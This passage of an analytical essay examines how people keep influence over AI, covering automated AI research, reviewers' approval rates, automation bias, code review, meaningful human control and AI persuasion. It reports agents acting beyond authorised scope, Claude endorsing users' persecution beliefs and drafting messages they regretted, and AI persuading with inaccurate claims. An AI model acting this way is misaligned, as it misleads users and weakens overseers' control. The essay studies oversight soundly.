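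OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says people still set its priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

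OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. This is weak evidence that people do the planning, because a plan can be very short. An agent could choose next year's main project in one sentence and then write a million lines of code to carry it out. All of OpenAI's figures are also self-reported.

METR's assessment is more independent, because its researchers reached their own conclusions after seeing internal data and interviewing staff. They found that people still control Anthropic's research and that AI speeds it up mostly as an assistant. They also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make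 the most important contributions to training models.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative. McCandlish says that publishing it would have shown other developers how to go faster. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress, but thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. This redaction is unfortunate because a lasting need for human judgement would be one such bottleneck.

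### An outside test of open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested research taste more directly. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble what a model expects. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional computing for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

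The agents did nearly all the engineering. They reviewed earlier work, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people fixed only one software bug. In a survey Kirgis and colleagues ran beforehand, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

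The agents began with hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, but gave them up after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which one author called "a huge leap". Both agents used less than half of their AI budget, though they could see how much remained.

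AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. But they listed serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents responded to criticism of the basis of their research by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They were bad at judging which results to trust and when to abandon an approach, which are both part of research taste. The experiment couldn't test whether the agents would choose good problems, because people had chosen the problems.

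Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own approach, but the scores were low enough that these biases probably don't explain them. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the problem wasn't specific to Claude. More capable models have come out since, so these results may already be out of date.

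### Whether adding a person improves the result

If AI is good at the engineering but has poor judgement, a person and an AI together should do better than either alone. Chess is the standard example of such a partnership and of how it can end.

Garry Kasparov lost a match to the computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both men could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the computers cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with machines could matter more than skill at chess. People began to call these teams of humans and computers centaurs.

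Chess engines kept improving until a human partner had almost nothing left to correct. Correspondence chess players are still allowed to consult engines, and at the top level nearly all their games end in draws. A player can choose an opening or decide which lines the engine should examine for longer, but overruling its choice of move is now far more likely to be a mistake than an improvement.

Research on other tasks has found similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than AI at the task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when AI was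 better.

The human-AI combinations did worse mainly at making decisions, such as classifying images or forecasting demand. They did better at creating things such as text, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. In nearly all the experiments, AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the results are better evidence about approving than about setting a goal.

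The pattern also appeared with a newer kind of AI in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial in which fifty doctors worked through written cases. The doctors who could use GPT-4 gained little from it. They scored 76%, compared with 74% for those with their usual resources, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

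In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas. Individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it. The study didn't test AI working by itself, so it doesn't show what the individuals added.

### Two views of research taste

Chess suggests that people can usefully direct AI only until it becomes good enough at the choices they were making. Some people expect the same to happen with research taste, while others think it may differ enough from chess to give researchers a lasting role.

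People who expect humans to keep their influence by directing AI can point out that research taste is hard to teach a model by trial and error. A chess engine in training gets the result of each game within minutes, but the results of choosing a research problem may take years to appear, and nobody knows what the rejected problems would have produced. Anthropic accepts that the judgement separating a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more computing power and data. It describes a future in which progress stalls for this reason, though it thinks this is unlikely.

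In a second future, which it says we are probably heading towards, AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results. In a third, AI systems design their own successors and people mostly oversee and check the work. Which of these futures we get depends largely on whether AI acquires research taste.

Anthropic expects AI to acquire this ability mainly because other qualitative abilities once seemed equally hard for it to acquire. Earlier language models couldn't explain jokes or keep track of what different people believe, but later ones could. The analogy is reasonable, but a test-setter can write thousands of jokes and check a model's explanations against human ones, whereas far fewer research programmes with known results are available for testing.

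A developer could perhaps use AI reviewers' verdicts to train agents, since the reviewers consistently rejected the weak papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. But the experiment included no good papers by the agents, and the reviewers might have rejected those as well. If so, training agents to satisfy the reviewers would teach the agents nothing about quality.

Anthropic also argues that great taste may rarely be needed. Ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. An AI that does this quickly could advance the field a long way even with mediocre taste.

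Taste also matters more when researchers can test fewer ideas. Suppose one of ten ideas is good, and a researcher with taste picks it 30% of the time, compared with 10% for someone choosing at random. Taste triples the chance of success if they can test only one idea, but makes no difference if they can test all ten. Making experiments easier to run therefore reduces the value of taste, but AI also produces more ideas to choose from. Anthropic says its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. If computing power remains scarce, good judgement about how to use it could become more valuable, whether that judgement comes from people or AI.

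The case for a lasting human advantage is weakest for judgements that experience can correct, such as whether an experiment will work or a result will hold up. Companies keep records of thousands of such judgements and their outcomes, and AI can learn from them. Research taste also includes a view of what is worth finding out, which depends on values as well as predictions. A researcher may work on malaria instead of baldness because she cares more about malaria, even if she is no better at forecasting than her colleagues.

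### Directing by right

Even if AI came to choose research problems better than any person, people might still keep the right to choose them. Similarly, a homeowner can insist on a kitchen her architect dislikes without showing that her taste is better than his, because it's her home.

A person directing AI can supply the standard of success as well as skill. In chess, the rules define winning, so a human partner can offer only skill, which stops being useful once the engine has more of it. But AI might know far more than the health minister about how to shorten waits without knowing better whether a child's wait should count for more than a pensioner's. Some philosophers think there are moral facts that AI could discover, but even they need not conclude that it should impose its answer.

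If people went on choosing ends while AI chose the means, the two would be hard to keep apart, because people often discover what they want by learning what they would have to give up for it. If an AI tells a health minister that it can halve waiting times by closing twenty small hospitals, she has to decide how much she cares about small hospitals. She might never have considered the question, and she would depend on the AI for much of what she knew about it.

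Competition could also make people give up the right to choose what AI works on, even if nobody takes it from them. By Amdahl's law, once everything else is instant, halving the time people spend choosing doubles output. A company that let AI choose its research problems might overtake one whose staff spent a week discussing them. The temptation is greatest when the company already has a simple aim, such as making its next model more capable, and only needs the fastest way to achieve it. But a charity that wants to cure a rare disease gains nothing by letting AI switch to a disease on which progress would be faster.

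Companies could agree to leave time for human choices, or governments could require it, but a narrow limit may move the work elsewhere. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of its possible cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so the total hardly changed. Similarly, if a rule protected human direction of only the most advanced models, work could move to other models, where AI would choose the problems.

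## Influence through approving what AI proposes

Even if AI chose its own problems, people could still insist on approving or rejecting what it proposed. Companies and governments often promise this when they say they will keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must review or authorise a system's output before it takes effect. People also use the phrase more loosely. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) lists three versions: a person prompts a chatbot, takes over from an agent to enter payment details, or checks finished work. Someone who only writes the prompt is directing the AI and hasn't approved anything.

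### What a refusal needs

Suppose a city engineer has to sign off on bridges that AI designs. Her signature lets her steer the outcome only if several things are true:

- She understands the designs well enough to tell good ones from bad ones.
- She has time to examine them.
- She has real alternatives, so she isn't choosing between this bridge and no bridge.
- She has the authority to refuse, and nobody builds the bridge anyway.
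- She can bear the cost of refusing, whether that is her job or another year of traffic jams.

People can have too little time to review what AI proposes, even when everything else is in place. Nobody can review each decision to intercept an incoming missile, and there can be too little time to review slower decisions too if fewer people share them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the American military's Maven system let 20 people match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

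Refusing an AI's proposal can hurt an overseer's career, which is easy to overlook because it isn't written into any law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends ensuring that overseers know they may override a system, and that doing so doesn't hurt their careers where employers measure how many cases they clear. An engineer with full legal authority to refuse may still sign a doubtful design if every refusal puts her behind her monthly target.

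### Approving what nobody understands

Christiano describes a case in which approval is difficult even without deadlines or pressure from superiors. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that no human can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or reject it because they don't understand it. If they always reject such designs, they permanently give up a large part of what AI could do for them.

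People can have good reasons to approve things they don't understand. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, because they could see that patients fell asleep and woke up again. Similarly, physicists who can't follow an AI's argument for an accelerator design could judge the design by how well it works. They could ask for a small version of the accelerator, compare its results with the AI's predictions and have a different AI look for dangers.

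People can judge an AI's proposal by testing it if they can survive its failure. They can't try out a new constitution or the release of an engineered organism at full scale and then undo it. People also learn from a test only whether that proposal works. To know whether a better one exists, they would have to rely on the AI that wrote the proposal or on a competing AI.

### Who chooses the options

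Political scientists use the term "agenda-setting" for deciding which options reach the approver. In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled how much influence this gives in cases such as Oregon school budgets, where voters could only accept or reject the school board's proposal. If they rejected it, the budget went back to a level fixed by law, which in some districts was too low to keep the schools open.

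In a simple model, the possible outcomes lie on a line, with the status quo at 0. The approver's ideal outcome is 5, the proposer's is 12, and each prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal. The approver will accept anything between 0 and 10, because every outcome in that range is at least as close to 5 as the status quo is. The proposer therefore offers 10. The approver accepts, and ends up as far from her ideal as she was before.

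She gains nothing over the status quo, but without her veto the proposer would have chosen 12 instead of 10. She moved the outcome without refusing anything, just as a monarch can shape the law if her ministers drop the bills she would reject. This works only if the proposer expects her to refuse 11. If she can't tell 11 from 10, or is known to sign whatever arrives, the proposer will offer 12.

Now suppose that refusing would leave her at −3 instead of 0, perhaps because the city has closed its own design office and its old bridges are failing. She will accept anything up to 13, so the proposer gets 12, as it would if she had no veto.

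Approvers could keep their right to refuse and still lose a great deal of influence if their alternatives get worse. A hospital that has dismissed its schedulers can't easily reject an AI's timetable, and a country that refuses AI designs may fall behind others that accept them. Keeping a workable alternative, such as staff who can still do the job, gives people influence even over proposals they never read, because it limits how much the proposer can get. If a proposal would create 10 units of value to divide, and the approver would have 4 after refusing, the proposer could get no more than 6.

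Competition between proposers also helps the approver. Suppose a second proposer's ideal is −2, and the approver can pick whichever offer she prefers. If the first proposer offers 8, the second can win with 3, the first can then win with 6, and so on until both offers are close to 5. Competition helps much less if the proposers want similar things. If their ideals are 12 and 9, the second will offer 9, and the first has no reason to go lower, because that would move the outcome further from 12.

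In this model, an obedient AI has no ideal of its own. The ideal of 12 comes from whoever instructed it, or from its training where the instructions were incomplete. A minister who asks three AI systems for rival plans may therefore gain little if the same department instructed all three. She would do best if she could amend the plan, since she could then write in 5, but amending a plan takes more expertise than rejecting it.

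### When refusing stops making sense

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the approver always knows what she is accepting, but real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are bad. She refuses half of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. That is 10 bad proposals and 49 good ones, so about 17% of her refusals are correct.

Now suppose the AI improves until only 2 proposals in 1,000 are bad, while the reviewer stays as good as she was. She refuses 1 bad proposal and about 50 good ones, so only about 2% of her refusals are right.

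Whether she should keep refusing depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the first case, her refusals do more good than harm if approving a bad proposal is at least five times as harmful as rejecting a good one. In the second, it has to be about fifty times as harmful. A bridge collapse easily meets that threshold, but a clumsy sentence on a website doesn't.

So as AI improves, a competent and conscientious reviewer has a good reason to refuse less often. Her colleagues will probably tell her to, since they see 49 of every 50 refusals turn out to be wrong. She could refuse only the most glaring cases. If she then caught a quarter of the bad proposals and wrongly refused 0.5% of the good ones, about 9% of her refusals would be right. But if the AI kept improving, that share would fall again.

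If she stops refusing altogether, one more bad proposal and fifty more good ones get through in every thousand, which may be worthwhile. But she would also lose her chance to stop bad proposals if they became common again, for instance because someone had changed the AI's instructions. Until then she would get good outcomes, but only through what Barry calls luck, which is getting what one wants without having to act.

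### How people review in practice

The reviewer in the example judges every proposal equally well, but real reviewers may also have automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system tells them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

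The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. Disagreeing also takes extra work in most workplaces, where accepting a proposal takes one click but refusing it means writing an explanation or doing the job oneself.

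Training and experience may help people reject wrong advice from AI. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 young people from the general public in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong and the picture showed enough to prove it, the estimated chance of following its advice was about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets. The cadets had studied AI, but they were also better at recognising aircraft in practice rounds and took the test three years after the public did, so it's hard to know how much the training contributed. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for the practice scores but not for the difference in timing.

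The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean that people trust AI too little more often than they trust it too much. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to be based on all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which a participant's first answer was already right and needed no change.

Rejecting correct advice can be disastrous. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode the system. The crew had a great deal of influence over the outcome, but that did not make their decision a good one.

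The evidence for automation bias is weaker among experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. The four that didn't detect it all used experts on realistic tasks. Automation bias therefore seems to come more from having little knowledge and little reason to care than from a fixed human weakness.

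However, experts may lose their skills. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Automation takes over the easy parts of the job and leaves people with the hard ones. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains that someone who has only been monitoring a process needs time to switch to controlling it, and may have lost the skill to do so. An operator who has to take over in an emergency therefore faces an unusually difficult situation with little practice.

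People who approve AI's judgements could also lose the skill to check them. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that pathologists who leave routine samples to AI may see too little of the normal range of cells to recognise when it is wrong. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, adds that professionals maintain their expertise partly by consulting one another, and that confident AI output gives them less reason to ask a colleague. Hospitals could have pathologists keep reading some samples unaided, but would have to pay for work that AI could do.

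Governments have nevertheless made human review a standard safeguard. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 40 such policies and argued that people cannot do what the policies require. Hindi (2025), in *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes him as saying that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. Green also objects that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the official who signs off on each decision. He would require agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. This requirement seems right to the extent that the human check is the reason for allowing the algorithm.

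### Reviewing AI's code

Programmers have more experience than most people in approving AI's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests (proposed changes that become part of the code). By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled, and the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

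| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention to give as demand for reviews grew.

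Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and bug fixes didn't become more common after AI-written changes. Perhaps the AI reviewers were good substitutes, or the human reviews they replaced had never caught much. But He and colleagues point out that their measures miss many defects, so they can rule out only a sudden collapse in quality, not a slow decline.

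Reviewers still scrutinized AI's work. AI-written changes were just as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. The problem was the volume of work, so a company could lose human review even if its staff did not especially trust AI.

Code from people who run many AI agents gets the least review from others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. For changes from contributors who ran fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%, or 40% when counting only projects that were active throughout the period. Only part of this gap is new, because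 about 50% of these contributors' changes were reviewed in early 2024, which was already below average.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Coding agents also ask for permission while they work, for example before deleting a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. As with the monarch's signatures, the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how much influence users have, because most requests are harmless. Judging their influence also requires knowing what they do when they ought to refuse.

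Anthropic had an outside firm test whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse dangerous commands proposed by an AI. During each coding session, one permission request displayed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, with a rate of about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

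In the same test, the testers would have added little to the automated check. They refused six dangerous commands that it let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Real users may do better than the testers did. The testers were working in a test environment where a bad command couldn't hurt them, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Its data from real use also favor the automated check, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose the mode themselves,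 so other differences between the sessions might explain the gap.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before acting, a much higher rate than for permission requests. Plans come up less often and are easier to relate to what the user wants, and rejecting one sets the user back little because Claude can write another. Plans therefore come closer to meeting the conditions that make a refusal useful. Some of these rejections were probably requests for changes, which are partly a way of directing the AI.

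Experienced users seem to approve fewer actions one by one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude act without asking in about 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises the study, this share rises to more than 40% with experience, while the rate at which users interrupt Claude rises from 5% to about 9%. These users may have given up little influence if they watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. But they may notice a problem too late to undo the action.

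### Ways to make approval count

If people can't keep up with AI's proposals, they could use AI to help check them. Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. However, a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI review didn't report less difficulty keeping up. The paper also mentions a company, StrongDM, whose instructions for AI agents forbid humans to review code.

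AI help can also make reviewers more credulous. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that human judges were hard to help once they had seen the output of an AI they knew was usually right. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that people rely less blindly on AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation, and that explanations help if they make the answer easy to check but can otherwise increase over-reliance. An AI that proposes a bridge could therefore help the engineer reviewing it more by giving her a load test she can run than by writing a persuasive report.

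An AI that screens proposals controls which ones the reviewer considers. If it forwards 10 proposals out of 1,000, she has time to study them but no influence over the other 990. She can regain some of that influence by writing the screening rules and checking a few of the proposals it didn't forward. If the AI's developer writes the rules, the developer has more influence over what gets through than she does.

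Sampling is a good way to check AI proposals. Suppose a reviewer picks 50 of 1,000 proposals at random and examines them thoroughly enough to recognise any bad one. If 2% of all proposals are bad, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one. If 0.2% are bad, the chance is about 10%. She will miss most bad proposals either way, but if quality falls sharply she will soon find out. Sampling is enough when people can correct mistakes afterwards, but it offers little protection against a single proposal that would do irreversible harm.

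Reviewers can also concentrate on the riskiest proposals, as some programmers already do. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects that accept some changes without review left 69% of agents' changes to tests unreviewed, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. But somebody has to recognise the risk first, and a risky change may look routine.

To keep reviewers alert, an employer could plant bad proposals, much as airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags. Adding 20 planted proposals to a batch of 1,000 that includes only 2 bad ones would raise the share of refusals that are correct from about 2% to 18%. The reviewer would again have a reason to refuse, and her employer would learn how many bad proposals she catches. But the employer would have to accept about 50 wrong refusals for each unplanted bad proposal she catches, or give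 her a way to have doubtful cases checked again.

People could instead approve rules and let AI apply them. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 approvals take more than eight hours. If 20 rules covered the same cases, a reviewer could spend 25 minutes on each rule in the same time. Legislatures already do this when they vote on tax law rather than on each person's tax bill. The high rejection rate for Claude's plans also suggests that people take more care over a few broad decisions than over many small ones.

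But people can approve a rule as thoughtlessly as an action. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed practically any command, so people had mostly written them to stop being asked. And if AI drafts the rules, whoever approves them faces Romer and Rosenthal's problem again, with more at stake in each decision.

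### Control without approving every action

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven have tried to define meaningful human control, a phrase from debates about autonomous weapons, without requiring a person to approve every action. They propose two conditions. A system meets the first, tracking, if its behaviour responds to people's reasons, so that it would act differently if they had good reason to want something else. It meets the second, tracing, if one can trace its behaviour back to a person who understood the system and could influence it.

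A tester who approves her fifty-first permission request without reading it is in the loop, but her click gives nobody meaningful control. An automated check that blocks a data leak could meet both the tracking and tracing conditions without any click, if its rules reflect what the company wants and their author understands how the check applies them. A benevolent AI that reads everyone's wishes correctly would meet the tracking condition, but if nobody could understand or correct it, it would fail the tracing condition and people would be relying on luck.

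These conditions are a better test of influence than a signature is, but they don't settle how much a person has to understand. The physicists who approve Christiano's accelerator might know its purpose, its test results and its worst plausible failure without following the design, and it is debatable whether that is enough. Tracing can also lead to very few people. If it ends with three engineers who wrote the rules for an AI that runs a country's hospitals, humans control the hospitals, but patients and voters have no part in that control unless they can influence the engineers.

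The European Union's AI Act also covers more than single approvals. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article requires people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm the result before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

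These duties don't apply yet. They were originally due in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 covers an overseer's understanding and authority in some detail, but it doesn't specify how many cases she may have to handle in a day or what she can choose instead if she rejects the output. An employer could give her a stop button and a course on automation bias, then send her a thousand recommendations to review in a morning. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counted as effective oversight, and evidence such as how many deliberately planted errors she caught would help them more than a record of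 her signatures.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the usual models of oversight assume a system that produces a result and hands it to a person. Agents take many actions along the way, and in 2026 some acted outside the scope that people had authorised. Approval covers only what reaches the approver, so people also need limits that don't depend on approval, such as keeping passwords, money and network access out of the AI's reach.

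## Whether people's judgements remain their own

Restricting an AI's access to passwords and money can stop it from acting without permission, but not from changing what people want to permit. Every route to influence depends on someone's judgement about what to ask for, buy, vote for or refuse. If AI forms that judgement, the person's choice still changes the outcome, but it may only reflect what the people who set up the AI had already decided.

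Suppose a town votes on whether to build houses in a forest, and 45% of voters would support the plan if they made up their minds without AI. If AI advisers argue for the plan and persuade one opponent in ten, support rises to 50.5% and the plan passes. Whoever told the advisers which side to take has then decided the outcome, even though every ballot counts as much as before and more than nine voters in ten vote as they would have without AI.

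One can judge how much of a choice is a voter's own by asking what would have changed it. If the opposite advice from an AI would have changed her vote, but different values would not have, she is only passing on the AI's decision. Most real choices depend on both the AI's advice and the voter's values.

### Deference, persuasion, manipulation and dependence

A person defers to AI when she accepts its answer because she trusts it, without weighing the reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments in which Shaw and Nave let 1,372 people consult an AI while solving puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Compared with having no AI, access to correct advice improved people's results and access to incorrect advice worsened them. Consulting the AI also made people more confident, even when it misled them.

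Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) contrasts it with using a calculator, which does the arithmetic while the student still works out how to solve the problem.

Persuasion gives a person reasons or information that she can weigh for herself. An AI persuades a voter if it tells her, correctly, that a rare bird nests in the forest and she changes her mind. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, as when a companion app plays on a lonely customer's guilt to stop him cancelling his subscription.

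A person depends on AI when they can't or won't decide without it, whether or not its advice is good. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found people who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. More accurate answers would help people who defer to AI but might make dependent people more dependent.

### Signs of lost judgement in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues tried to measure how often conversations with AI put people's judgement at risk. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values.

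They also use the example of a forest. A resident might wrongly believe that it is only scrubland. She might feel pressured to put the economy before nature, although the economy isn't what she cares about most. Or she might have AI write her comment to the planners and send it without noticing that it misstates her view. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see, value or act well, so sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS are not disempowered.

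Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment. They took 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model filtered out clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe.

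According to Anthropic, the potential for distorted beliefs was severe in about 1 conversation in 1,300. The figure was 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

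In the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' theories that somebody was persecuting them, called their partners "toxic", or wrote messages that users sent word for word to relatives and lovers. Users had usually asked for this, and few pushed back. Some later regretted the messages, and the researchers report the phrase "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%.

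The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got better ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's scripts or moral verdicts. This is unsurprising, because the researchers identified these cases partly by expressions of regret. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations highly. Moderate and severe potential became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't say why.

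The exact rates are uncertain. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations as severe cases of distorted belief, or 1% of those that passed the filter. If it wrongly gave that rating to one in a hundred of the filtered conversations, its mistakes could account for all the severe cases. The researchers compared its ratings with a person's on only 50 conversations. The two ratings were the same 74% of the time and within one level of each other 96% of the time, but the sample was too small to rule out a 1% error rate.

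The true rates could also be higher. In a test, the filter removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential, and people who regret following Claude's advice may never tell it. A transcript can't show what somebody would have believed or done without Claude. A man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him might have become just as convinced on his own.

Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which owns the data. Anthropic acknowledges that studies published by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions, and has begun letting outside institutions run studies of their own.

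### AI against expert persuaders

Randomised experiments can measure AI's effect on people's judgements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four, with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

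| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but they improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

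The AI won largely by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted well how far people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were false.

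Persuasion is hard to tell from manipulation when an AI gives more reasons than a person can assess. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, more than anyone can weigh in a quarter of an hour. A person who changes her mind because there seem to be so many reasons is partly deferring to the AI, even if each reason is sound.

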